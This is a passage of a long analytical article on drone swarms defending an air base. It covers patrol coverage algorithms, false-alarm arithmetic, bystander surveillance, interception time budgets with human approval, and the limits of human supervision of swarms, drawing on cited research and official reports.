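Cᵢ = ∫_Vᵢ q φ(q) dq ÷ ∫_Vᵢ φ(q) dq

Each drone therefore flies towards Cᵢ at a speed proportional to its distance from that point. *Gossip Coverage Control for Robotic Networks* (2009) describes the procedure as one in which every robot repeatedly exchanges positions with its neighbours, works out its own region, and moves to that region's centre.

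Suppose two drones share 1,000 metres of fence, every part of it equally important, and start at the 100-metre and 300-metre marks. The boundary between their regions is at 200 metres. The first drone is already at the centre of its region, but the second has to move to 600. That shifts the boundary to 350, so the first drone moves to 175 and the second to 675. After a few more rounds they settle near 250 and 750, which is the best arrangement. If one fails, the other takes over the whole fence and moves to the middle. Kallenborn describes this as "self-healing".

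Each drone needs only its neighbours' positions, and the method still works if these arrive late. But the drones may settle into a poor arrangement. With two important places, such as a gate and a fuel store, too many drones can gather at one and stay there, because no small move by any single drone would improve the swarm's overall coverage.

The drones end up hovering in place, which is enough if each camera can see its whole region. Otherwise, they have to patrol.

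### Assigning jobs by auction

Drones on watch also get one-off jobs, such as checking a heat source by the east fence or looking at a van stopped on the public road. A widely used method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, assigns these jobs by an auction in which the bids are scores. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) describes its two alternating phases. First, each drone bids on the jobs that score best for it, for example because they are close. Then neighbouring drones compare bids. If two drones have claimed the heat source, the lower bidder gives it up and bids on something else. The phases repeat until no two drones claim the same job.

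According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), this process always ends without conflicts. The resulting assignment can still be poor because the algorithm treats jobs as independent. Two heat sources 50 metres apart, for example, are probably best left to one drone, so the 2026 version has robots bid on groups of nearby jobs. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) warns that the classic auction algorithm from which such methods descend can produce arbitrarily bad assignments when jobs keep appearing and each drone must visit several.

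Agreement also takes time. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies a version of the algorithm to satellites, where waiting for full agreement left no time for scheduling. The urban patrol version avoids this by always keeping a usable assignment ready. It also limits each drone to one job so drones do not wander from building to building.

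### How often a patrol passes

If n drones fly evenly spaced around a closed perimeter of length L at speed v, one of them passes any given point every L/(nv) seconds. Dumitrescu, Ghosh and Tóth (2014) note in *On Fence Patrolling by Mobile Agents* that no schedule can shorten this interval when the drones are equally fast. They cover at most nv metres of perimeter per second, so they need at least L/(nv) seconds to cover all of it.

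Suppose the air base has a 20-kilometre perimeter and eight drones that fly at 10 metres per second. The revisit time is 20,000 ÷ (8 × 10) = 250 seconds. An intruder walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses a 100-metre cleared strip in about 67 seconds. If the intruder arrives at a random moment, a drone has about a 27% chance of passing during the crossing. An intruder who watches the drones first can start just after one has passed and always finish crossing before the next one arrives.

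To guarantee a sighting, the revisit time can be no longer than those 67 seconds, which requires 30 airborne drones. An intruder running at 5 metres per second would cross the strip in only 20 seconds, so guaranteeing a sighting would require 100 airborne drones.

These figures favour the swarm by assuming that the drones keep a constant speed and recognise everyone they fly over, and that the intruder has nowhere to hide. They also assume, too strictly, that a camera covers the full width of the strip but only a single point along the fence. If a camera sees 100 metres of fence at once, 27 drones are enough to catch the walker.

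A border section is harder to patrol than a closed loop, because drones have to turn back at the ends. For n drones flying at the same speed v along a line of length L, the best possible revisit time is 2L/(nv), twice that for a loop of the same length. Eight drones on a 20-kilometre line would leave some points unwatched for 500 seconds, and guaranteeing a sighting would take 60 drones. The best schedule that Dumitrescu and colleagues found for drones of unequal speeds shortens the revisit time by only about 4%.

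Thirty drones on 20 kilometres of fence means one for every 667 metres. At the same spacing, fixed cameras that can see 333 metres in each direction could watch the fence continuously. On flat ground, these cameras could sit on masts and would not need batteries. The case for drones is stronger where hills or buildings block the view, where the base is temporary, or where an attacker is likely to start by destroying the fixed cameras, as Hamas did in 2023.

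### Replacing drained drones

Most drones can stay in the air for less than an hour, according to *A Distributed Energy Relay Framework for Sustainable Drone Missions* (2026). If each drone at the air base flies for 30 minutes and then charges for 60, keeping 30 in the air takes 90 drones. One airborne drone must be replaced every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If 1% of these handovers failed, the fence would have about 14 gaps a day.

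Ninety drones is also a minimum. In *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand*, Ramesh and Thomas (2026) calculate how many spares a fleet needs from R, the ratio of recovery time (including the flight home and charging) to flight time, rounded up to a whole number. If m drones are in the air and run low at perfectly even intervals, mR spares are enough. For the air base, R is 2 if the flight home takes no time, which gives 60 spares and the total of 90, with no margin for a drone that comes back late. Ramesh and Thomas recommend m(R + 1) spares, which covers the case where all the drones run low together. The air base would then need 90 spares and 120 drones in total.

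The extra spares made a large difference in their simulations. In the hardest scenario, with ten active drones and an R of 3.39, a fleet with 40 spares completed only 0.2% of its missions without running short. With 46 spares it completed 69.9%, and with 50 it completed 99.8%. In these inspection missions all the drones launched together, so their batteries tended to run low together. A permanent patrol can stagger its launches, so the air base might manage with somewhat fewer than 120. However, the simulations assumed unlimited chargers and no breakdowns, which both reduce the number of drones needed.

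Drones can also share the work according to battery level. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes uncrewed boats guarding a larger vessel. The boats with the most charge patrol while the others loiter nearby to save energy, so a patrolling boat is more likely to have enough power left to chase an intruder.

### A formal guarantee of surveillance

In *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (July 2026), Rastgoftar tried to prove in advance that a swarm with rotating members would cover its area. The method states the mission's requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "this is always true" or "this happens within a set time".

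A few drones, called anchors, hover at fixed points and broadcast their positions. The rest are workers, and each steers by the positions of exactly three other drones. The mission repeats a cycle of stages, and at each stage the software moves some workers to parts of the area that have too few drones.

The specification has three main guarantees for the patrol: the groups of workers rotate in a fixed order, each worker comes within a set distance of its desired position before the stage ends, and the drones look at at least a chosen share of the area by the end of a full cycle. The last guarantee holds largely because the planner adds stages until the cycle reaches that share.

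Rastgoftar tested the method in a simulation with 17 multicopters, five anchors and 12 workers, over eight stages. The area was 52 by 52 metres, less than half a football pitch. Each drone could see a circle on the ground with a radius of 2.5 metres, and the target was 100% coverage. The published results include one worker's path, which stays close to its desired positions, but not the coverage the swarm achieved.

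The coverage guarantee is of limited use to a guard because seventeen circles of that size cover at most 12% of the square at any moment, so a person could walk between them. The drones look at every point once per cycle, which is useful for finding a parked vehicle or a hole in the fence but much less useful for catching someone who is moving. The anchors also never land, even though the drones are rotated because their batteries run down quickly. The simulation does not include wind, broken links or failed drones. The proof shows that the coordination rules are consistent, but a base commander would also need to know how often they fail outdoors.

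### Central and distributed coordination

A swarm also has to merge what its drones see. If three drones film the same person, the guard should get one alert, not three. In the simplest arrangement, every drone sends its position and detections to one central computer, which combines them and plans all the routes. That computer has data from the whole swarm, but it is also a single point of failure, and Kallenborn expects a central hub to limit the swarm's range and slow its reactions.

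*Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how robots can share a patrol record without a central planner. For each cell of the map, every robot stores an estimate of how long ago any robot last visited and the time of its latest information about the cell. Robots within radio range exchange these records and keep the newer entry for each cell. Each robot then chooses where to go next by weighing the time since the last visit against the travel time.

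A swarm's patrol involves two delays: the time since a robot last visited a cell of the area, and the age of the base's latest information about that cell. The second matters more to a guard, because a drone that films an intruder while out of radio range is no help until it reports. One patrol method therefore gives each robot a reporting priority that rises with time away from the base. When two robots meet, the one with more recent contact with the base takes over the other's reporting duty. Some robots end up as couriers near the base and others as explorers further out, although nobody assigns these roles.

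In simulations with up to 14 patrolling robots on a 600-metre square, the average time since the last visit was 20–30% shorter than with the next-best method and roughly half as long as with a method that requires unbroken contact with the base. With four patrolling robots, the latter method could not reach the distant parts of the area. All the methods compared were distributed, so the result doesn't show that distributed patrols beat central ones.

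Kobayashi and colleagues point out that distributed swarms are hard to predict partly because operators can't see the local exchanges between robots. A fixed base has less need to accept this unpredictability than a moving force does, since it can place radio stations all along its fence. The base could plan centrally while the radio links work and have the drones fall back on local rules when the links fail.

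### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the cameras pick up 1,000 objects a day, including dogs, joggers and delivery vans, and one of them is hostile. Suppose also that the classifier is right 99% of the time on both hostile and harmless objects. It will almost certainly flag the hostile one, but it will also flag 1% of the 999 harmless ones, or about ten, so only one of the roughly eleven alerts that day will be real.

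In general, if p is the share of objects that are hostile, s the share of hostile objects that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake, then:

share of alerts that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here that is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Many people expect close to 99% because they overlook how rare hostile objects are. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a known remedy, which is to count cases, as in the paragraph above, instead of using percentages.

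Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks. The false-alarm rate limits how well such software works, and may have to be as low as one in 100,000. The air base would need the same rate for 99% of its alerts to be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the problem remained and that people still lacked a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate was.

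The US Border Patrol has had this problem with ground sensors. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) covers a network of more than 11,000 buried sensors and 255 camera sites. The sensors could not distinguish illegal crossings from legitimate activity, so agents had to investigate nearly every alert. About 90% of their responses were to false alarms, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005). That is close to the air base's ratio, but partly by coincidence, because these sensors reacted to vibration or metal and did not classify what they detected. The cameras did not turn automatically towards a triggered sensor, a fault that a swarm could fix by sending a drone to look.

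If a second drone checked every alert and its errors were independent of the first drone's, the ten false alerts a day would fall to one every ten days, and about nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be real. But two drones with the same camera and software will often misidentify the same deer, so a different kind of sensor or a person is a better check.

The consequences of this ratio depend on what an alert triggers. If a guard looks at a picture after each alert, checking ten false alerts a day takes a few minutes. If each alert releases a weapon, the swarm attacks ten harmless people or objects for every intruder, or more than 3,600 a year, even though its classifier is 99% accurate. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the swarm would miss more intruders.

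The ratio of real to false alerts also depends on how many of the objects are attacking drones. If 100 of the 1,000 are, the same classifier produces 99 real alerts and nine false ones. Automatic force is therefore much easier to justify during a mass attack than on an ordinary night. If a base switches it on for the attack, someone also needs to switch it off afterwards.

### What degrades the watch

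Kobayashi and colleagues tested weak links by allowing robots to exchange only a fiftieth as much data. The time between visits grew by less than 10%, and the base's information became up to 15% older on average. When they switched off a fifth of the robots, the patrols slowed only in proportion to the number lost, though they ran this test once for each swarm size. Jamming could be worse than either, because it can cut every link at once. The drones could continue their patrol using increasingly old records, but the guards would receive no alerts.

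Losing accurate positions may be more dangerous, because all the coverage and patrol methods described here depend on them and the swarm can fail without anyone noticing. If false satellite signals shift a drone's estimated position by 200 metres, it films the wrong stretch of fence but records the right one as visited, so neighbouring drones may skip it.

Weather affects both the cameras and the schedule. The Border Patrol's cameras had trouble in bad weather even though some were thermal. Wind slows a patrol even when half the route is downwind. On a long, narrow perimeter parallel to a wind of 5 metres per second, a drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second covers the ground at 5 metres per second against the wind and 15 with it. Because the drone spends much longer on the upwind leg, the revisit time for eight drones rises from 250 to 333 seconds.

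The classifier's 99% accuracy applies only to objects like those in its tests. It may misclassify a new type of delivery drone, or a person under a thermal blanket, far more often. If its error rate on harmless objects rises to 5%, the base gets about 51 alerts a day, still with one real intruder among them. Guards would notice the extra alerts, but they would miss an intruder whom the software had labelled as a deer.

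### What the swarm records about bystanders

A patrol dense enough to spot any intruder also films everyone else nearby. With 30 drones in the air, one passes each point on the perimeter every 67 seconds, or about 1,300 times a day. This produces a nearly continuous record of who comes and goes at a house beside the fence. The drones also record drivers on the public road, and a border patrol would cover whole villages. Little public information is available about how long armed forces would keep such footage or who could search it. A swarm that deletes everything except alerts is much less intrusive than one that stores all its footage, though people on the ground may not be able to tell which kind is overhead.

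False alerts also affect bystanders. In testimony reported by Biesecker, the inspector general told Congress that the Border Patrol's false alarms came from things like local traffic, trains and animals. At the air base, false alerts would send a drone or a patrol car to ten harmless people or objects a day. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025) describes perimeter drones that scan for abnormal heat or movement as well as unauthorised entry. Such drones may well flag a night-shift worker who walks home along the fence at 4 a.m.

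The risk would grow if a base linked its recordings to individuals and searched them for suspicious patterns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that tracks 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone with 15 or more matches. The average innocent person has five matches, but in a city of a million the system still wrongly flags about 226 people.

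People whom the system watches more closely are much more likely to reach the threshold by chance. By the same formula, someone with ten chance matches instead of five is about 370 times as likely to reach it. Residents near a base could easily be in that position because the drones see them every day. Raising the threshold would protect everyone to some extent, but Pollanen shows that it cannot remove the gap between heavily and lightly watched groups.

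## How a swarm identifies and intercepts an attack

An attacking drone may leave less than a minute to respond. NAVAIR/NAVSEA's *Counter-UAS SBIR Open Topic* (2026), a briefing for companies by two US Navy commands, describes an engagement window of 30 to 90 seconds. In that time, operators must tell small drones from birds, civilian aircraft and sensor noise. A person or an automated system must also choose a defender, authorise force and check that it worked.

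### Seven decisions

Intercepting an attacker takes seven decisions in sequence, and a mistake in any of them can let the attacker through or bring down the wrong aircraft.

| Link | Decision | Usually made by | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | Which sensor readings belong to the same moving object | Software | Two attackers flying close together count as one, and one of them meets no interceptor |
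| Classify | Whether the object is a drone, and whether it is hostile | Software, sometimes with an operator | The base attacks a friendly or civilian aircraft, or ignores an attacker |
| Assign | Which defender goes after which attacker | Software | Two defenders chase one attacker while another gets through |
| Authorise | Whether to use force | An operator during the attack, or a commander beforehand | The base attacks the wrong object, or approval comes too late |
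| Engage | How to steer to the target | Software on the interceptor | The interceptor misses, or switches to another object |
| Confirm | Whether the attacker is out of action | Software or an operator | A damaged attacker flies on, or a second interceptor goes to waste |
| Stop | When to call off an interceptor or end automatic defence | An operator, or a time limit | The swarm keeps attacking after the threat has gone |

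Small drones are hard to track because they hover, turn suddenly and can look like birds or swaying trees, as the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Even perfect tracking does not show whose drone it is. The Navy wants software that predicts a swarm's "collective intent" and weighs its flight paths, payloads and distance from sensitive areas. Those clues are useful but can mislead, because a survey drone that has lost its signal may also fly straight at a runway.

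A fast drone further out may arrive before a slower one nearby, so assigning each defender to the nearest attacker is not enough. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) ranks attackers by how soon they will reach the protected area and how uncertain the sensor data are. Its method also limits how often defenders change targets. Without this limit, small changes in the ranking could send an interceptor back and forth between two attackers until both had passed.

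It can be hard to confirm that jamming has worked. A jammed drone may fly home, move to a preset point or hover, according to CBO. A drone hovering over the runway may have lost contact with its pilot, or it may still be filming under the pilot's control. A jammer attacking a single drone's channel has to stay on that drone until it is out of action, and cannot engage drones on other frequencies in the meantime.

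Unlike a shell, an interceptor drone can circle over the base or turn to a new target after launch, so an operator who notices a mistake may still be able to call it off.

### Two indoor experiments and a simulation

Three research projects from 2026 cover different parts of this chain. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) deals with tracking and steering. The team built one defender drone, not a swarm, that finds and tracks an intruder using only its own camera and computer. Like a goalkeeper, it moves sideways, up and down to stay between the intruder and the protected area, but it does not chase or ram the intruder.

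The team trained the detector on about 184,000 drone images and then on 3,494 images of the DJI Neo, the small commercial drone that played the intruder. The software keeps even very weak detections, since a blurred target may produce only those. A filter then discards a weak detection if it is too far from the target's last position. On a sequence of 1,827 frames, the filter removed all 30 false detections and only one real detection.

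The drone flew in an indoor space about 20 by 40 metres and 5 metres high, against an intruder piloted by hand. In one flight of 104.5 seconds, 3,065 of the detector's 3,326 messages (92.2%) contained a valid detection. Gaps in detection matter mainly if they last half a second or more, because the software then drops the target and starts again. An attacker flying at 40 metres per second covers 20 metres in half a second.

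The 92.2% measures how steadily the drone kept its target in sight, not how often it stopped the target. Yousuf and colleagues ran several trials but give no blocking rate, because the outcome depended on the human pilot and on safety interventions. They limited the defender to 1.6 metres per second sideways and 2 metres per second vertically for safety. The flights did not test whether the software could tell a hostile drone from a friendly one, because the intruder was the only other drone in the room.

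Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, flew a very small swarm of real drones. Three quadcopters circled a moving ground robot while a fourth attacked it. Each defender adjusted its speed to stay evenly spaced between the drones ahead and behind, and the circle stretched in the direction the robot was moving. The drones exchanged no messages and did not use satellite positioning.

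When the attacker comes within 3.5 metres of the robot, the defenders leave the robot and encircle the attacker. If it comes within 1 metre, they shrink the circle until they hit it. In the published run, the defenders began circling the attacker after 4.1 seconds and closed in at 43.6 seconds, when the attacker crossed the 1-metre line. Their estimates of the attacker's position were typically off by 3 to 4 centimetres. The drones landed just before the final collision to protect the equipment.

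The quadcopters were too small to carry the necessary sensors, so a motion-capture system in the room measured their positions, and the researchers added random errors to imitate onboard sensors. They also assumed that every drone could see in all directions with nothing in the way. The experiment is good evidence that the coordination rules work on real aircraft, but it does not show whether drones could sense one another well enough outdoors.

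Silveria and colleagues leave to future work the case where several drones attack at once and the swarm has to split up. This is a serious gap for base defence, because the three defenders all go after one attacker and leave the robot unguarded against a second. The test for hostility is also crude, because any unknown drone within 1 metre counts as a threat, and nobody approves the collision. The drones send no messages that an enemy could jam, but without a radio link an operator could not call them off.

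*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a design for coastal surveillance in which radar and a radio receiver must both indicate a drone before the software records a "candidate target". A camera must then confirm the target within a set time. The software creates an intercept mission only if an operator also authorises one. Every piece of evidence has an expiry time, so the system cannot combine an old radar track with a new picture.

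Each vehicle also carries analogue circuits between its controller and its motors. They block commands that would tip the vehicle too far or drive it into an obstacle, even if an enemy has taken over the software. These circuits limit only how a drone moves, so they would not prevent an interceptor flying within those limits from hitting the wrong aircraft. A drone meant to ram its target would need an exemption from the collision guard.

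The design paper contains a worked example but no measurements. A follow-up, *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), ran the system in a simulator with two drones and a ground vehicle against one intruder. The autopilot software was real, but the vehicles, sensors and safety circuits were simulated, and a scripted program played the operator.

With instant approval, the system took an average of 12.2 seconds to go from first detecting an intruder to creating an intercept mission. It spent nearly all of that time waiting for the intruder to come into range of the other sensors. The system never created a mission in 60 runs in which the sensors disagreed, the camera evidence came late or the operator refused. But because it requires the sensors to agree, it also never confirmed the threat or responded when the intruder approached from a direction the camera did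 not cover.

Late approvals also failed. The system created a mission in all 20 runs when approval came 10 seconds after the threat was confirmed, and in none when it came after 20 seconds. By then the evidence had expired, so the expiry time also limits how long a person can deliberate.

Borghoff and colleagues then attacked their own system by injecting false radar, radio and camera data. In all ten runs, the software confirmed a threat that did not exist. Only the operator's refusal, which the researchers had scripted, prevented a mission. A real operator looking at the same false data might well have approved the mission.

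In another attack, the control software ignored the safety veto and flew a drone into a building every time. A separate gate between that software and the autopilot prevented all ten crashes. An early version of the software also made two drones collide, because it kept reassigning the intruder to whichever drone was nearest until both converged on it. The safety layer failed to prevent this collision because each drone's only proximity sensor pointed forwards, and the drones met from above and below. The researchers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

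### A 75-second time budget

None of these projects tested a fast attack by many drones, but arithmetic shows how little time an operator would have. Suppose ten drones fly at 40 metres per second towards the air base's fuel store, and sensors detect all of them 3 kilometres away. The drones would arrive in 75 seconds. Suppose also that software takes 10 seconds to classify the group, and an operator then needs 15 seconds to approve each interception.

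The interceptors are kept beside the fuel store and fly at 60 metres per second. They must intercept their targets at least 300 metres from it, partly because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. A drone disabled at a height of 200 metres takes about 6.4 seconds to fall and, without air resistance, would travel another 255 metres towards the fuel store.

The attackers reach the 300-metre line after 2,700 ÷ 40 = 67.5 seconds. An interceptor needs 300 ÷ 60 = 5 seconds to get there, so it must launch by 62.5 seconds. The operator finishes the first three approvals at 25, 40 and 55 seconds, but would finish the fourth at 70. One operator can therefore authorise three of the ten interceptions in time.

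In general, let D be the detection distance, m the minimum distance for an interception, v the attackers' speed and u the interceptors' speed. The last useful launch is at:

T = (D − m) ÷ v − m ÷ u

If classification takes c seconds and each approval takes a seconds, one operator can approve (T − c) ÷ a interceptions, rounded down. Several operators who share the targets can each approve that many.

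| Situation | Last useful launch | Interceptions authorised, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 3 km, one operator approving singly | 62.5 s | 3 |
| Detection at 2 km | 37.5 s | 1 |
| Detection at 4 km | 87.5 s | 5 |
| Detection at 6.9 km | 160 s | 10 |
| Two operators | 62.5 s | 6 |
| Four operators | 62.5 s | 10 |
| One approval for the whole group | 62.5 s | 10 |
| Interceptors at 98 m/s | 64 s | 3 |

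Faster interceptors hardly help, because flying takes up so little of the time. *This 1-pound drone killer is the size of a Subway sandwich* (Cawley, 2026) describes an interceptor that can exceed 220 miles per hour, or about 98 metres per second, which would give the operator only two more seconds.

Earlier detection helps far more, but detection range depends on the sensor. CBO puts radar detection of small drones at about 6 miles under good conditions, which would leave time to approve 14 interceptions one at a time. Radio receivers reach about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) and cannot detect a drone that sends no signal. Trees, buildings and hills shorten these distances. Breaking Defense's *Air Force counter-drone lab requests ideas to track and kill small UAS* reports that the Air Force's base-defence laboratory has asked companies for equipment that can track the smallest drones at up to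 2 kilometres. At that distance, one operator could authorise a single interception.

An operator who has 15 seconds to assess ten objects has 1.5 seconds for each. Approving an attack on the whole group solves this problem, provided that every object is an attacker. If one is a friendly drone returning to base, the approval also authorizes an attack on it.

The budget so far assumes that interceptors never miss. Suppose instead that each one succeeds four times in five and confirming the result takes five seconds. After a group approval at 25 seconds, the interceptors meet the attackers at 45 seconds, 1,200 metres out, and on average two attackers survive. Confirmation comes at 50 seconds. If a second launch needs a new 15-second approval, it comes at 65 seconds, which is too late. If the original approval covered repeat attempts, the second launch can happen immediately, and on average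 0.4 attackers get through.

A fully automatic defence would launch at 10 seconds and have time for three attempts, leaving an average of 0.08 attackers. In this example, dropping individual approvals produces most of the improvement, and removing the person altogether adds much less.

### The military case for automatic defence

If every interception needs its own approval, an attacker can defeat the base by sending more drones. With the same timings, the defenders would need 34 operators to approve 100 interceptions, while software can classify and assign 100 targets with little extra delay. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argue that US drone defences lack scale and urgency. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report's recommendations include "increasing automation in decision-making". The Pentagon's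 directive exempts some supervised defences of bases from senior review.

People can still intervene after an automatic launch. If the software launches at 10 seconds, an operator has 26 seconds to abort before the first collisions. That is enough time to check one target carefully or glance at all ten, though this depends on how well people can supervise a swarm under pressure.

The cost of interceptor missiles strengthens the case for swarms. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, a study of Russian attacks on Ukraine, puts the price of a Shahed attack drone at about $20,000 to $50,000, while one interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars. Russia has often accepted the loss of more than 75% of its drones to wear down Ukrainian defences. At a 75% loss rate, it sends four drones, worth $80,000 to $200,000, for each one that gets through. If Ukraine shot down the other three with missiles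 costing $300,000 each, it would spend $900,000.

American forces have faced a worse cost ratio, sometimes using interceptors costing millions of dollars against drones worth about $50,000, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*, which summarises Pettyjohn and Campbell's findings. A defender may also run out of missiles before it runs out of money. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* describes a country that produces 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of success, against an enemy that can fly 5,000 drone sorties. Even if each missile were fired at a different drone, about 4,050 drones would get through.

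Comparing the price of a missile with that of a drone can also mislead. A $300,000 missile is good value if it saves a tanker aircraft, and CSIS credits Ukraine's growing stock of interceptors, radars and short-range defences with helping to keep the cost ratio favourable. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) calls the problem "far larger than a simple cost-exchange calculation" and stresses sharing data so that any sensor can guide any weapon. Shared data could also allow earlier detection, giving people more time to decide.

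A cheaper defence does not have to be automatic. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* (2026), proposes armed jet trainers, which would spare frontline fighters and scarce air-to-air missiles. Low cost is linked to automation only indirectly, because cheap interceptors are most useful in large numbers, which are difficult to approve one at a time.

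More operators would be affordable at a fixed base, at least for defence against ten drones. CBO estimates that a layered defence for a site 5 miles square would cost $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, and that 66 additional soldiers, enough for three shifts, would cost $6.6 million a year, or about $100,000 each. Four operators on each of three shifts would cost about $1.2 million a year. The argument for automatic defence is much stronger against 100 drones, although CBO warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the layered defence.

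### Risks to aircraft and people below

Automatic interception is difficult at an air base because the base's own aircraft use the same sky. Patrol drones and returning interceptors may be only metres from an attacker, and jets may be landing during the attack. In 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down two friendly aircraft that were much larger and easier to identify than small drones. *Countering Swarms* (Bell, 2022), an article by a US Army colonel, warned that soldiers trained to guard against ground threats lack the knowledge to fight drones while avoiding friendly aircraft. Automation could reduce that burden, but only if the software has accurate information about every friendly flight.

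Interceptors could hit civil aircraft in both peace and war. An airliner normally identifies itself by radio, but a glider or microlight may not, and a medical helicopter may fly low and change direction at short notice. A base can close the airspace around it during an attack, but a pilot already inside may need more than 75 seconds to leave. On an ordinary night, when most alerts are false, automatic interception would endanger these aircraft for very little benefit.

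The danger also extends beyond the territory a commander controls. In late August 2026, the US military used a laser to disable three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. The Pentagon alleged that drug cartels operated them, according to CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* (2026). Corpi's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026) reported that officials did not at first disclose whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico. A laser fires no interceptor that could fall to the ground, but CBO warns that a beam that misses could blind someone or damage a satellite.

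The risk to people on the ground depends on the weapon used. Bullets that miss can hit people when they fall, and missiles carry a high risk of harming people nearby. CBO considers interceptor drones without warheads safer, but wreckage or the attacker's explosives could still land in a civilian area. Yousuf and colleagues want any outdoor use of a system like theirs to include a mechanism that protects bystanders.

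For that reason, CBO expects that policy may limit how far out interceptors can operate, which would leave the defenders less time. Suppose the air base's fence, with the public road just beyond it, is 600 metres from the fuel store. To keep every collision inside the fence, the base must hold its interceptors until 50 seconds after detection. They meet the attackers at 60 seconds, too late for a second attempt. The base could send two interceptors at every target from the start, but that doubles the number it needs and puts more wreckage in the air. Otherwise, it must either give up the second attempt or launch earlier and put people on the road at risk.

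## What one person can supervise in a swarm

The pilot of a single drone steers it directly and corrects it if it turns too far. A swarm operator can't steer a swarm this way. In the 2019 analysis of swarm control, Verbruggen explains that a swarm is an abstraction and only the individual drones physically exist. An order to spread out along a fence changes how each drone behaves, and the new formation arises from how the drones react to one another. Engineers can rarely work out in advance which rules will produce the formation they want, so they make small changes to the code and run the swarm again until it behaves as intended.

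The result of a command to a swarm is hard to predict because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with each added drone. An operator cannot always tell from a swarm's shape how well it is performing. Engineers can check that every drone meets its specification, but that does not prove that the group will behave as intended. Verbruggen cites some researchers who think it may even be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm starts acting dangerously.

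The operator also works from a slightly outdated summary, because live updates from every drone would take too much bandwidth and passing them through a leader adds delay. Timing matters because a swarm needs a while to settle after each command. If an operator keeps ordering a half-scattered swarm to regroup, it may scatter further, so it is sometimes best to wait, though most people do the opposite in an emergency. Roboticists call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that need constant control or split-second decisions, and intercepting drones is such a task.

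Most of this evidence comes from simulations and laboratories. The problems are worst in decentralised swarms, so an air base that plans its patrols on one central computer would avoid some of them.

### Four ways to command a swarm

Someone guarding an air base could control a swarm in the four ways Verbruggen describes: changing the algorithm, adjusting its settings, controlling a single drone, or altering the virtual environment to which the drones respond.

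| Command | Example | What the operator can foresee | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | Keep watch on the fuel store | The intended result, but not which drone goes where | The whole task |
| Draw a boundary | Stay inside the fence | Where the drones will be, if they know their own positions | Any flight across the line, without having to notice it |
| Choose a tactic | Surround the intruder | The general pattern, if engineers tested it in similar conditions | The tactic, after the drones have had time to change formation |
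| Take over one drone | Steer a camera towards a parked van | That drone's path, but not how its neighbours will react | That drone |

Verbruggen expects tactics to be the usual method in battle. The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on "playbooks" of predefined behaviours from which an operator picks one. Choosing a play is quick, but an operator facing a situation the designers did not imagine has few suitable plays.

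Taking over one drone gives the most precise control, but only over that drone, and it needs a fast, continuous radio link. Operators can also place virtual markers on the map to attract or repel drones. They need to know closely how the swarm behaves to use these markers well, so the method suits experts better than beginners.

A boundary is the most useful of the four for protection because it works even when nobody is paying attention. It still depends on accurate position data, so a drone misled by false satellite signals can cross the public road while its software registers it as inside the fence.

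### The OFFSET trials

The best evidence on how many robots one person can handle comes from OFFSET, a swarm programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at an Army urban training site at Fort Campbell. Two commanders took turns supervising small drones and ground vehicles that searched the site for hostile people, explosives and a high-value target. The commanders worked in a closed room and could not see the robots directly, but a virtual-reality headset showed them a 3D model of the site.

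The commander usually started with a mission plan that the team had written beforehand, and triggered its phases one at a time. After that, the commander issued tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could assign robots to a tactic by naming each vehicle, naming a group, or letting the software pick suitable robots nearby. Adams compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. Adams told Oregon State University that one person can't drive that many vehicles individually.

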